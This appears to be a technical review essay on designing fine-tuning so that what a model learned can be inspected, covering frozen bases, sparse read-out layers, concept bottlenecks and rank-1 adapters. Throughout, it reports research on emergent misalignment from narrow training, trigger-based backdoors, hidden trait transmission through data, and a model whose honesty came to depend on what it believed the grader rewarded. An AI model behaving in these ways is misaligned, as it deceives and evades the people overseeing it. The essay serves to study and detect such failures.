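# Designing training so that what a model learned can be inspected afterward

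## What a training run changes and what inspecting it would require

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, teaches the model to predict text. Later, smaller stages, together called fine-tuning, train it to act as an assistant, write code or solve mathematics problems. Developers test the model after each stage, but only for things someone thought to test. Researchers working on inspectable training look for ways to examine what a stage changed, either by confining the change to a small, structured part of the model or by comparing the model's internals before and after. Here, the base model is the model before the training run being inspected, even if it had already been fine-tuned, and the update is everything that run changed.

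When a developer fine-tunes a model and its scores on the target task rise, usually nobody can say what else the model learned. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a mild case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. No drop in test scores revealed the problem. The company eventually traced one cause to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, where it had unknowingly encouraged the habit with high rewards.

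Other side effects are worse. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, up from 0% before the training. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching purposes.

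Reading the training data is a poor substitute for inspecting the model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that number sequences written by a misaligned model could make another model trained on them misaligned, even after the researchers deleted every answer containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations.

### Weights, layers and updates

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this passage in terms of a residual stream: a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer as two additions:

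x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. A read-out layer then turns the last vector into a probability for every possible next token. Most of the weights are in the matrices the blocks use to read from and write to the stream.

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example answers and adjusts the weights so that those answers become more probable. Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies no answers to copy. The model writes its own, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In RL with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, a checking function gives the score: it compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, for example. *DéjàQ* (2026) states the quantity that training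 maximises as the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(new model ‖ reference model)

where r is 1 if answer y to problem x passes the check and 0 if it fails. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, and β sets its weight. A check of this kind covers only the result, so training also reinforces whatever habits happened to accompany a correct answer. OpenAI found that late in RL a model's honesty had come to depend far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The test required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then gave it a task it could not finish without that tool.

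Whatever the method, the outcome for each weight matrix is

W′ = W + ΔW

and in full fine-tuning, where every weight may change, ΔW is as large a table of numbers as W. *TopoTuner* (2026) counted the weights that moved by more than a millionth when Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8.0 billion weights, went through full fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The count was 2.2 billion. Such figures depend partly on how finely the computer stores each number. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, at first stored weights in a coarse format and found that 77–98% never changed. With a finer format, at most about one in 100,000 stayed put.

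The overall shape of ΔW is also a poor guide to what the model learned. Altaf found a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones that together still held most of the update's energy (the sum of the squared changes). In a 0.5-billion-weight model, the strongest direction in a typical matrix held 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% for random noise. Training on preference labels produced the same shape and the same directions whether the labels were real or half of them had been swapped at random. The update's size is no better a guide, since a random update as large as a real one cut a model's accuracy on GSM8K from 60% to 5%.

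Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts ΔW from the start. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze W and trained two thin matrices whose product is the update:

ΔW = (α/r)BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank. The factor α is a fixed scaling factor. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered base model. A rank-1 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 weights, compared with 16,777,216 in the matrix itself. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, rank-1 adapters for every matrix in Llama-3.1-8B have about 3 million weights in total.

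Hu and colleagues wanted to save memory and storage, and interpretability was no part of their purpose. But at rank 1 the update also has a simple form. A is a single row a, B a single column b, and for an input x the adapter adds α(a·x)b. It measures how far x points along one direction and writes that much of another. (At higher ranks many different pairs B and A give the same product, so the individual directions need not mean anything.)

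### Tools for looking inside

Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to separate them. An SAE is a small network trained on the activity vectors at one point in a frozen model. It represents each vector as a combination of a few active entries from a dictionary, which typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the vector has dimensions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total activity of the entries. Researchers then label each entry, or latent, by looking at the texts that activate it most. Zhang and colleagues list the known faults: some latents never activate, broad latents can absorb specific ones, and the reconstruction is imperfect, so it omits part of what the model computes.

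Ablation means switching a component off, by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measuring how the behaviour changes. Unlike a label, which gives only a correlation, it gives causal evidence, but it can mislead when other components can do the same job. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, tested fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by both keeping and undoing selected changes from fine-tuning. Keeping only the changes to one part of the attention blocks recovered 43–87% of the gain in accuracy. On a task involving charts, undoing only those changes did not reduce accuracy.

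A steering vector is a fixed vector added to the residual stream while the model runs. Adding a vector that corresponds to a trait strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took their vectors from an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the activity of GPT-4o. They compared the model's activity before and after fine-tuning, an approach called model diffing, and found a latent that responded to what they called a toxic persona. Adding the latent's direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from models that fine-tuning had made misaligned suppressed such answers.

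### The argument for freezing the base model

If the base model's weights stay frozen and training can alter only an added part, switching that part off restores the original model exactly. Every difference in behaviour between the two models must therefore come from the added part. An inspector has thousands or millions of numbers to study instead of billions, and knows that the run changed nothing else. This follows from the construction and needs no experiment, provided the inspector can confirm that the base weights did not change.

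Whether the restriction is practical depends on what fine-tuning normally does. If it mostly brings out abilities that the base model already has, a small trained part may be enough. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) provides the classic evidence for that view. The researchers used models small enough, and tasks artificial enough, that they knew what each model had learned. In the main experiment, they first trained a small transformer to count how often the letters a, b and c occur in a string, with very few examples for b. They then fine-tuned it to count only b and planted a shortcut in the new data by making b occur exactly once more than a, so a model that could already count a had only to add one.

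The fine-tuned models relied on the shortcut, doing well on strings with the planted pattern and failing on strings without it. They also seemed to have lost the ability to count occurrences of a, but removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and reduced performance on the new task. Jain and colleagues used the term "wrapper" for the thin addition that fine-tuning had made.

They found something similar in models that write short stories in simple English. They trained these models to stop producing plot twists, and then trained them to produce twists again. In one model, the first training reduced twists to 12% of stories, and 30 steps of retraining brought them back up to 56%. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 44% after 300 steps. Safety training that works this way would leave the unwanted ability in the model, and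 a few steps of further training could bring it back.

These were toy systems, and the neuron-removal result held for fine-tuning with a low learning rate, which makes small adjustments at each step. In larger models, where the change occurs seems to depend on the training data. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned for tutoring in which 75–93% of the update's energy went into the read-out layer, the last layer of the model. The model had mostly memorised its material, and 748 of the 750 descriptions it produced were copied word for word from a bank of 100 training phrases. Training that preserved more variety lowered the read-out layer's share to 66–80%, and to 41% in one setting, because changing that layer alone could no longer meet the training objective.

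Researchers still dispute whether RL gives a model new capabilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that both supervised fine-tuning and RL can make behaviours more reliable when the model can already reach them, and treats extending that reach as a separate effect. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) holds that the answer may vary, depending largely on whether the base model already produces complete correct solutions. It cites experiments in which the base model had the separate skills but had never seen them combined. RL taught it combinations that carried over to new tasks, so it did more than add a wrapper around existing capabilities.

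The wrapper picture also shows the main weakness of the frozen-base argument. A small trained part can activate anything the base model already contains, so a small update may have large effects, produced mostly by mechanisms in the frozen base, which nobody set out to inspect. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such mechanisms in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before giving it any harmful training. He had the model read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded the difference in the residual stream. Across four unrelated subjects, the differences lay largely along the same few directions.

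Fine-tuning on bad advice then made 27.7% of the model's answers broadly misaligned. When Nadaf blocked those directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. The evidence comes from one model, and the block also prevented the model from learning the narrow task. Still, the result fits Wang and colleagues' finding that RL also produced broad misalignment, even though a bare score carries far less information than example answers. They suggested that training may have used a representation the model already had.

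All of these are narrow training runs, and *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an objection by Minder and colleagues that such runs are an unrealistic stand-in for full training, which mixes in ordinary data. The objection concerns how often large side effects occur. Even if they are rare, a description of the adapter alone is insufficient because a frozen base model can supply them.

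### What an overseer would need to know

Each method in the following sections therefore faces the same three questions:

- How much capability does the restriction cost, compared with full fine-tuning on the same task?
- Is the update readable, in the sense that a person can correctly describe its parts?
- Is the description complete, in the sense that it leaves out nothing the run changed in the model's behaviour?

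Even when an update is readable, a description of it may be incomplete. Someone might correctly label a rank-1 adapter's direction as "careful checking of sums" and miss that it also makes the model more stubborn in conversation. Completeness is much harder to establish than readability, because it is a claim about every possible input. Betley and colleagues produced models with a backdoor, meaning that they were misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. A description based on prompts without the trigger would have omitted the misalignment.

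The answers also depend on what the inspector has access to. The developer's own staff can hold the base and finished weights, the training data and the reward code, and can repeat a run with one thing changed. An outside evaluator may have the finished model but no base model to compare it with, and would then have to take the developer's word for the frozen-base argument. A regulator may see neither model and have to judge from documents, so a method is useful to them only if someone else can check its result and record the evidence.

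## Training only the read-out layer of a frozen network

The simplest way to confine learning is to freeze a network and train only its read-out layer. The frozen layers turn each input into a list of numbers, its features. For every possible answer, the read-out layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the whole update is one table of weights. Each entry says how much a feature counts for or against an answer. (A steering vector added just before the read-out layer, which a later section covers, shifts the scores in the same direct way.)

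The table of weights can still be far too big to read. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048 features, and ImageNet, the photo collection researchers usually train it on, has 1,000 classes. The table has one weight for each pair of feature and class, or about two million in total.

### Sparse read-out layers

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, got rid of most of those weights. They took networks that could already do a task, computed the features of every training example, and fitted a new read-out layer using the elastic net, a standard statistical penalty on weights. For a numerical target, the fit minimises

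(1/2N) ‖Xβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ [ (1 − α) · ½‖β‖₂² + α‖β‖₁ ]

Here X holds the features of the N examples, y the correct answers, β the weights and β₀ a constant. The first term is the prediction error. In the brackets, ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and penalising it drives unhelpful weights to exactly zero. The squared term keeps the remaining weights small, and α sets the balance between the two. The researchers fitted layers ranging from dense to empty by varying λ, and chose the sparsest one whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. Classification uses the same penalty with a different error term.

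On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the original dense layers and the sparse ones. The last two columns give the accuracy when a layer is limited to its largest weights, ten per class for images and five for text.

| Task | Dense layer | Sparse layer | Dense, largest weights only | Sparse, largest weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos | 74.0 | 72.2 | 58.5 | 69.8 |
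| Places-10 scenes | 83.3 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 77.4 |
| Film-review sentiment | 91.5 | 90.4 | 53.1 | 90.4 |
| Toxic comments | 83.3 | 82.5 | 55.4 | 82.3 |
| Insulting comments | 72.7 | 77.1 | 50.0 | 75.8 |

Sparsity usually lowered scores by one or two points, though it lowered them by six on Places-10 and improved the insult classifier. Reading only the biggest weights of an ordinary layer is risky because the classifier may hardly depend on those features. In the film-review row, the dense classifier did barely better than guessing with only its top five features, and it still scored 91.3% with those five removed.

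Wong and colleagues tested whether people understood sparse layers better than dense ones. They showed online workers pictures of five features that a layer used for an unnamed class, along with each feature's weight. The workers then chose which of three photos the model would rate highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time when the features came from the sparse layer and 36% when they came from the dense one, while guessing would give 33%.

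The sparse layers also exposed an unexpected fault in a toxicity classifier that other researchers had retrained to stop treating mentions of religious and other identity groups as signs of abuse. In the sparse version, words for those groups now counted strongly as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments made the sparse classifier label 74% of them harmless. The same change made the original dense classifier mislabel 62% of them, so the fault was also present in the model from which the sparse version was made.

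### What freezing the features costs

Wong and colleagues' networks had already learned their tasks, so the figures measure only the performance lost to sparsity. Learning a new task by training only the last layer is a harder test. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach, known as linear probing, with full fine-tuning on ten image-classification datasets. On test images like the training images, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and linear probing 83%. On images from a different source, such as sketches instead of photographs, linear probing was more accurate, averaging 66% to full fine-tuning's 59%.

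They explained the reversal with a simplified network that computes v·Bx, where the matrix B extracts features from the input x and v is the read-out layer. Full fine-tuning changes B only along combinations of the training inputs, so B extracts the same features as before from any input perpendicular to all of them. But v has adapted to the changed features of the training inputs, so it produces the wrong output for these new inputs. Stopping the training early does not help.

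Training the read-out layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network did help. This changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did, and scored 1 point higher on familiar images and 10 points higher on unfamiliar ones. But the resulting update is harder to inspect than one confined to the read-out layer, because the second step can change every weight. Linear probing also lost its advantage when the pretrained features were poor or the new images closely resembled the old ones.

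Later work on language models suggests that frozen features often contain enough information for a yes-or-no judgement. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, trained linear classifiers on the activations of a frozen Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct to separate medical messages describing a hazard from harmless ones. The best classifier ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time. The model's own written answers identified only 65 of 144 hazards.

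The two figures measure different things, and the first probably makes the features look better than they are. Physicians wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and 132 of those were hazardous. The other 200 were real patient messages, of which only 12 were hazardous. A classifier that only distinguished physician-written cases from patient messages would score about 83% on the ranking measure.

A read-out layer has to do more to write text than to sort messages. Changing that layer alone was not enough for the tutoring model described earlier once its training preserved more variety.

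### Named concepts, and what leaks past them

A sparse layer leaves someone to work out what each feature means. Concept bottleneck models, in the form that Koh and colleagues gave them in 2020, settle the meanings in advance. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, define one as a network in two parts,

ĉ = h(x), ŷ = g(ĉ)

where h scores a list of human-chosen concepts and g predicts the answer from those scores alone. The training data must therefore label the concepts as well as the answers. A bird classifier might score "black wings" and "medium-sized" before naming a species. A user who sees a wrong score can correct it and get a new prediction, which researchers call an intervention.

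The main objection is that the scores can carry information that their names do not mention. Suppose a network gives "black wings" a score of 0.91 for crows and 0.93 for ravens. Both scores mean yes, but the last layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a case with handwritten digits in which concepts that were uninformative about the answer still led to high accuracy. Even a few continuous scores preserve some of the structure of the original image. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the quantity precisely:

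leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is uncertainty about the answer y, c is the set of yes-or-no concepts, and ĉ is the set of continuous scores. Leakage is how much the scores reduce that uncertainty when the yes-or-no value of every concept is already known. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that when there is leakage, a score of 0.9 no longer means a 90% chance that the concept is present. A score can also carry information about other concepts, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes as a smaller problem and sometimes a useful way for the model to correct its own errors.

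One way to prevent leakage is to learn the concepts separately from the task and pass on only a yes or no for each concept. This removes leakage by definition, but accuracy then depends entirely on how complete the list of concepts is. Richer concept scores recover accuracy but tend to leak more, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model has to get information from somewhere else. On a bird-identification task with just 22 concepts, a model built to minimise leakage reached 47.6% accuracy. Another model, with 500 additional unnamed units, reached 73.3% and scored the concepts about as well. It also improved when a user corrected its concepts, which not all leaky models do. Espinosa Zarlenga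 had trained it to answer well when given the correct value of every concept.

The paper also tests whether the leaky model used the concepts in the same way as the low-leakage model. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species fell on the same concepts in both models, compared with 4.5 for two low-leakage models trained from different random starts. This is good evidence that the concepts kept their role, but weaker evidence that they explain the answers. Many small weights can together outweigh a few large ones, as the film-review classifier showed, and the leaky model has 500 unnamed units that supply such small weights. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that explanations from such a model are partial but argues that they are still useful. That is a fair defence for a doctor checking a diagnosis, but partial explanations are not enough for someone verifying a training run, because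 26 points of accuracy came with the unnamed units.

Laguna and colleagues do without the bottleneck. They keep an ordinary network and train a small classifier to detect concepts in its internal activity. To intervene, they look for the smallest edit to that activity that makes the classifier's output match the user's correction, then run the rest of the network on the edited activity. To make corrections more effective, they can also fine-tune the layers after the edit while keeping the earlier ones frozen. On chest X-rays, networks fine-tuned for this purpose responded better to corrections than concept bottlenecks did. Users can change an answer by correcting the concepts, but the network can also use anything else it has computed.

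### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Most concept bottlenecks for text have been classifiers with a single concept layer near the output. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) instead places concept units at several layers of the transformer, but the model learns these units itself, so they do not come with names.

The largest attempt to build a general language model this way is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they inserted a concept module just before the read-out layer. It splits the final vector h into three parts:

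h = k + u + ε

The part k is a weighted sum of directions for about 33,000 named concepts, and u is a similar sum for roughly 100,000 concepts that the model learned without names. The remainder ε is whatever k and u miss. Because the read-out layer is linear, the score of every possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at any position. The company had first built a separate system to label more than a trillion tokens of text with the named concepts.

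The contributions add up exactly, but much of the total comes from parts that have no name. After instruction tuning, named and unnamed concepts together supplied 89% of the total size of the contributions, and the remainder, ε, supplied 11%. Because the 89% combines both kinds of concept, it does not show how much the named ones explain by themselves. Guide Labs tried dropping ε in small trial models but kept it because the models lost too much capability without it. This supports Espinosa Zarlenga's argument about incomplete concept lists.

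Steerling-8B scored below the average for open models of similar size, but its concept module may be responsible for only part of the difference, because the other models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models released between 2023 and 2025 ranged from 48.2% to 67.3% and averaged 57.8%. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

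Madsen and colleagues also trained much smaller models with and without the module, and concluded that it adds a small penalty that stays constant with scale. The smallest models are weak evidence for a trend, since at 10 million weights the concept module made up 89% of the model. The researchers note that this raised the small models' losses and made improvement with scale look steeper.

Instruction tuning also nearly doubled the measured overlap between named and unnamed concepts, from 1.5 to 2.9 on the company's index, although training included a penalty against that overlap. So a fairly ordinary fine-tuning run made the two kinds of concept less distinct, even in a model built for inspection.

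If the named concepts drive the output, changing them should change what the model does. Such changes worked poorly after pretraining. Roughly a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed the model towards them. Further training on such interventions raised the average score for expressing the intended concept from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

Basu and colleagues independently tested Steerling-8B on their medical cases by changing the values of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. The best of their simple settings corrected 17 of the 85 hazards that the model had missed in the physician-written cases, but made it miss 25 of the 47 it had correctly detected. Changing random concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 correct detections, and the difference was not statistically significant.

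The test is somewhat unfair because the model's list of concepts may lack the ones that triage needs. Basu and colleagues describe the concepts as medical, but Guide Labs drew them from general web text, code, mathematics and academic writing. The test also covers only one task. Even so, the result shows that an exact account of the last step may reveal little about a decision made largely in the earlier layers.

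### The features underneath

A readable last layer shows how a network uses its features but not what those features respond to. Wong and colleagues inferred that from pictures and word clouds, and such labels can be wrong. Labels that researchers assign to components before training can also be wrong. The frozen-base argument does not apply to Guide Labs' work, because they trained the whole network along with its concept module. It also does not apply to *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tunes an entire image classifier to make it easier to explain.

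Even when the features stay frozen, the new read-out layer can give weight to a feature that responds to a backdoor's trigger. Examining the features more closely may not reveal it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that backdoors can be hidden in some kinds of network so that no efficient inspection finds them, even with full access to the weights and training data.

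## Rank-1 adapters that taught reasoning and broad misalignment

A new read-out layer can only reweight features that the frozen network already computes, while an adapter inside the network can change the computation at any layer without changing the base weights. Whether anyone can interpret such an adapter depends first on its rank.

### Why rank 1 is a special case

A LoRA adapter of rank r has r units. Each reads along one row of A and writes along one column of B, and an inspector would like to label both. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, set out why such labels are ill-defined above rank 1. For any r × r matrix M that has an inverse,

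BA = B(M⁻¹M)A = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

so an adapter built from BM⁻¹ and MA makes exactly the same update with different units.

Take a rank-2 adapter on a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and let M be [1 1; 1 −1], where the semicolon separates the rows. Both of these products give the same update:

[2 0; 0 6] · [1 0; 0 1] = [2 0; 0 6]

[1 1; 3 −3] · [1 1; 1 −1] = [2 0; 0 6]

Suppose the first input measures arithmetic and the second measures rudeness. In the first version, each unit reads one input, so an inspector would label the units "arithmetic" and "rudeness". In the second version, one unit reads the sum of the inputs and the other reads the difference, so the inspector would choose quite different labels. No test of the model's behaviour could show which labels are right, because both versions give the same outputs. For example, when the input is (3, 1), the units read 3 and 1 in the first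 version and 4 and 2 in the second, but the output is (6, 6) both times.

At rank 1, M shrinks to a single non-zero number m. The read direction a becomes ma and the write direction b becomes b/m, so both still point along the same lines. Only the scale and the sign remain open. Each adapted matrix then yields one number per token, the reading a·x. (A later section covers a sparse adapter that removes most of the ambiguity at higher ranks.)

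This makes the units well defined but doesn't necessarily make what they learned simpler. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) compared adapters of different ranks and found that higher ranks activated more features. The angle between the adapter's features and the base model's stayed at about 74 degrees regardless of rank.

### A reasoning adapter with 448 readings

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) made the fullest attempt to read a rank-1 adapter, in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*. They attached a rank-1 adapter to each of the four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices in every layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers and 32 billion weights. The 448 adapters together have less than 0.03% as many weights as the base model. They were trained on 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.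 This was supervised fine-tuning, although R1 itself had learned to reason largely through RL.

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly in competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond). The last two columns show the rank-1 model with some of its adapters switched off.

| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-1 adapters | Full fine-tuning | Rank-1, attention adapters off | Rank-1, feed-forward adapters off |
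|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 | 13.3 |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 84.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 51.5 | 50.5 |

The adapters recovered 73%, 86% and 90% of what full fine-tuning gained. Those percentages look more exact than they are. AIME has 30 questions, so the adapted model solved 15 and the fully fine-tuned one 18, and on GPQA-Diamond the two were two questions apart. Still, the cost in capability was plainly small for this dataset, which held only about 10 million tokens. A larger one might teach more than 448 directions can hold. (The next section but one takes up how well LoRA does in general.)

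To find out what the directions meant, Ward and colleagues ran the adapted model over its own training data and, for each direction, collected the 64 passages with the strongest readings. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then described what the passages had in common and judged how well the description fit. It rated 22% of the directions as having one clear meaning, roughly the same rate as for ordinary neurons in the base model. But the adapter directions were more likely than neurons to respond to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the connecting phrases of reasoning. One responded to the word "Wait", which R1 writes when it is about to reconsider. Another responded to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules.

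An SAE trained on all 448 readings together, with about 16 latents active at a time, gave clearer units. The researchers discarded the latents that never activated and kept roughly 2,000 of the 3,584. GPT-5 mini rated 62% of these as clear and another 22% as broad but consistent. Three of the clearest, which the researchers picked by hand, were one for "Hmm" and similar signs of hesitation, one for the word "is" when it states an equality in a definition, and one for the formula for the volume of a sphere.

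Training the SAE on the adapter itself probably helped. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* reports that SAEs trained on a base model failed to reconstruct what adapters had added, and warns that an audit relying on such SAEs could miss the adapter's contribution.

The labels have two gaps. All the passages came from the training data, so the labels describe what the adapter responds to in worked solutions, but not what it does when a user asks for a poem or for advice about a divorce. They also describe only what a direction reads, not how it affects the model. A unit that responds to "Wait" might cause the model to reconsider, or it might just reflect that the model is reconsidering.

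Steering could have settled this, but Ward and colleagues called their results inconclusive. When they added adapter directions to the model's activity, they usually saw no effect until the strength was more than 50 times normal. The model then became very prone to writing "Wait" and backtracking, but behavior at that strength is weak evidence of what a direction does at its usual strength. The researchers also suspect that their automatic labels often miss a feature's true role.

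The ablations give firmer but less detailed causal evidence. Switching off single adapters changed the model's output most in the middle and late layers, particularly layers 44, 45, 46 and 62, and the feed-forward adapters mattered more than the attention ones. But the two groups depend on each other. On GPQA-Diamond, the feed-forward adapters alone kept 28% of the gain and the attention adapters alone kept 17%, so more than half of it depended on having both. On AIME, the model with only its attention adapters solved four questions, three fewer than the base model. Labeling each of the 448 directions correctly would therefore still not explain how they work together, including through the frozen layers between them.

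### Broad misalignment from a single adapter

Rank-1 adapters have also been the main tool for studying emergent misalignment, the broad misalignment that Betley and colleagues produced as a side effect of training models on insecure code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. A single rank-1 adapter in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was enough to make the model broadly misaligned.

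Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *An Emergent Mirage* with the risky financial advice and one rank-1 adapter. Banks and Huang, in *Reversing Emergent Misalignment Using Simple Self-Distillation*, started from a model of the same kind. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) also produced the effect, using insecure code and adapting only one layer of a 32-billion-weight model.

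*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a companion paper by largely the same team, used nine rank-1 adapters to compare their roles. Six contributed to misalignment in general, and two contributed only when the conversation was about the subject of the training data. An inspector would want this kind of finding because it separates the narrow behavior the data taught from the general misalignment that came as a side effect. The comparison was possible because each adapter gives a single reading.

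Restricting an adapter to rank 1 makes it easier to read, but it may also make broad misalignment worse. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code at several ranks and asked each model eight open questions unrelated to code. At rank 1, 10.4% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64 and 0.3% with full fine-tuning on the same data. The rank-1 model also hardly learned to write insecure code, producing it only 1.4% of the time, compared with 5.4% at rank 64.

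Their explanation is that a very small adapter has too few parameters to learn a mechanism just for writing insecure code. The easiest way to fit the data is then to strengthen a malicious persona already in the base model, which also affects its behavior on other tasks. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, had proposed much the same idea and tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on the coding version of the same model. Misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, peaked at around rank 50 and then fell. The rates were only about 2%, and most of the effect came from two of the questions, so the peak may be noise.

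The two studies differ on where the danger is greatest, and neither shows that small adapters are always worse. In Drake and Eberstadt's own runs, models with 7 and 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank. Even full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned.

### Whether one direction fits every fine-tune

If all such models went wrong in the same way, an inspector could learn the signature once and look for it everywhere. *Convergent Linear Representations* made a strong case for this. The method takes the average activity in the residual stream during a model's misaligned answers and subtracts the average during its aligned ones. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a misalignment direction v. To ablate it, the researchers remove the part of the activity h that lies along it:

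h′ = h − (h·v)v

Directions from models trained on different datasets were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Ablating a direction taken from one fine-tune also suppressed misalignment in others, including ones with larger adapters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, again found that different fine-tunes converged on one representation.

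However, all three datasets in the original comparison consisted of people asking for advice and getting bad advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extended the test to other kinds of data in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, in line with the earlier work, but the cosine between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Format alone made a large difference. When the researchers rewrote the medical advice as programming tasks with the same content, the cosine between the two versions was 0.46 in a Qwen model.

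The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Ablating its own direction cut this to 1.3%, but ablating the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. An inspector who applied a standard remedy from another case would therefore have more than tripled this model's rate of misaligned answers.

High cosines can also be misleading because activity in the residual stream is concentrated along a few directions. Two vectors may look alike merely because both have large components along those directions. When Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this, the cosine between the directions for financial and extreme-sports advice dropped from 0.57 to 0.04. The closest pair, medical advice and insecure code, reached 0.27. For comparison, repeating the insecure-code training with a different random start gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84.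 Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the directions for different datasets share a component but are largely distinct.

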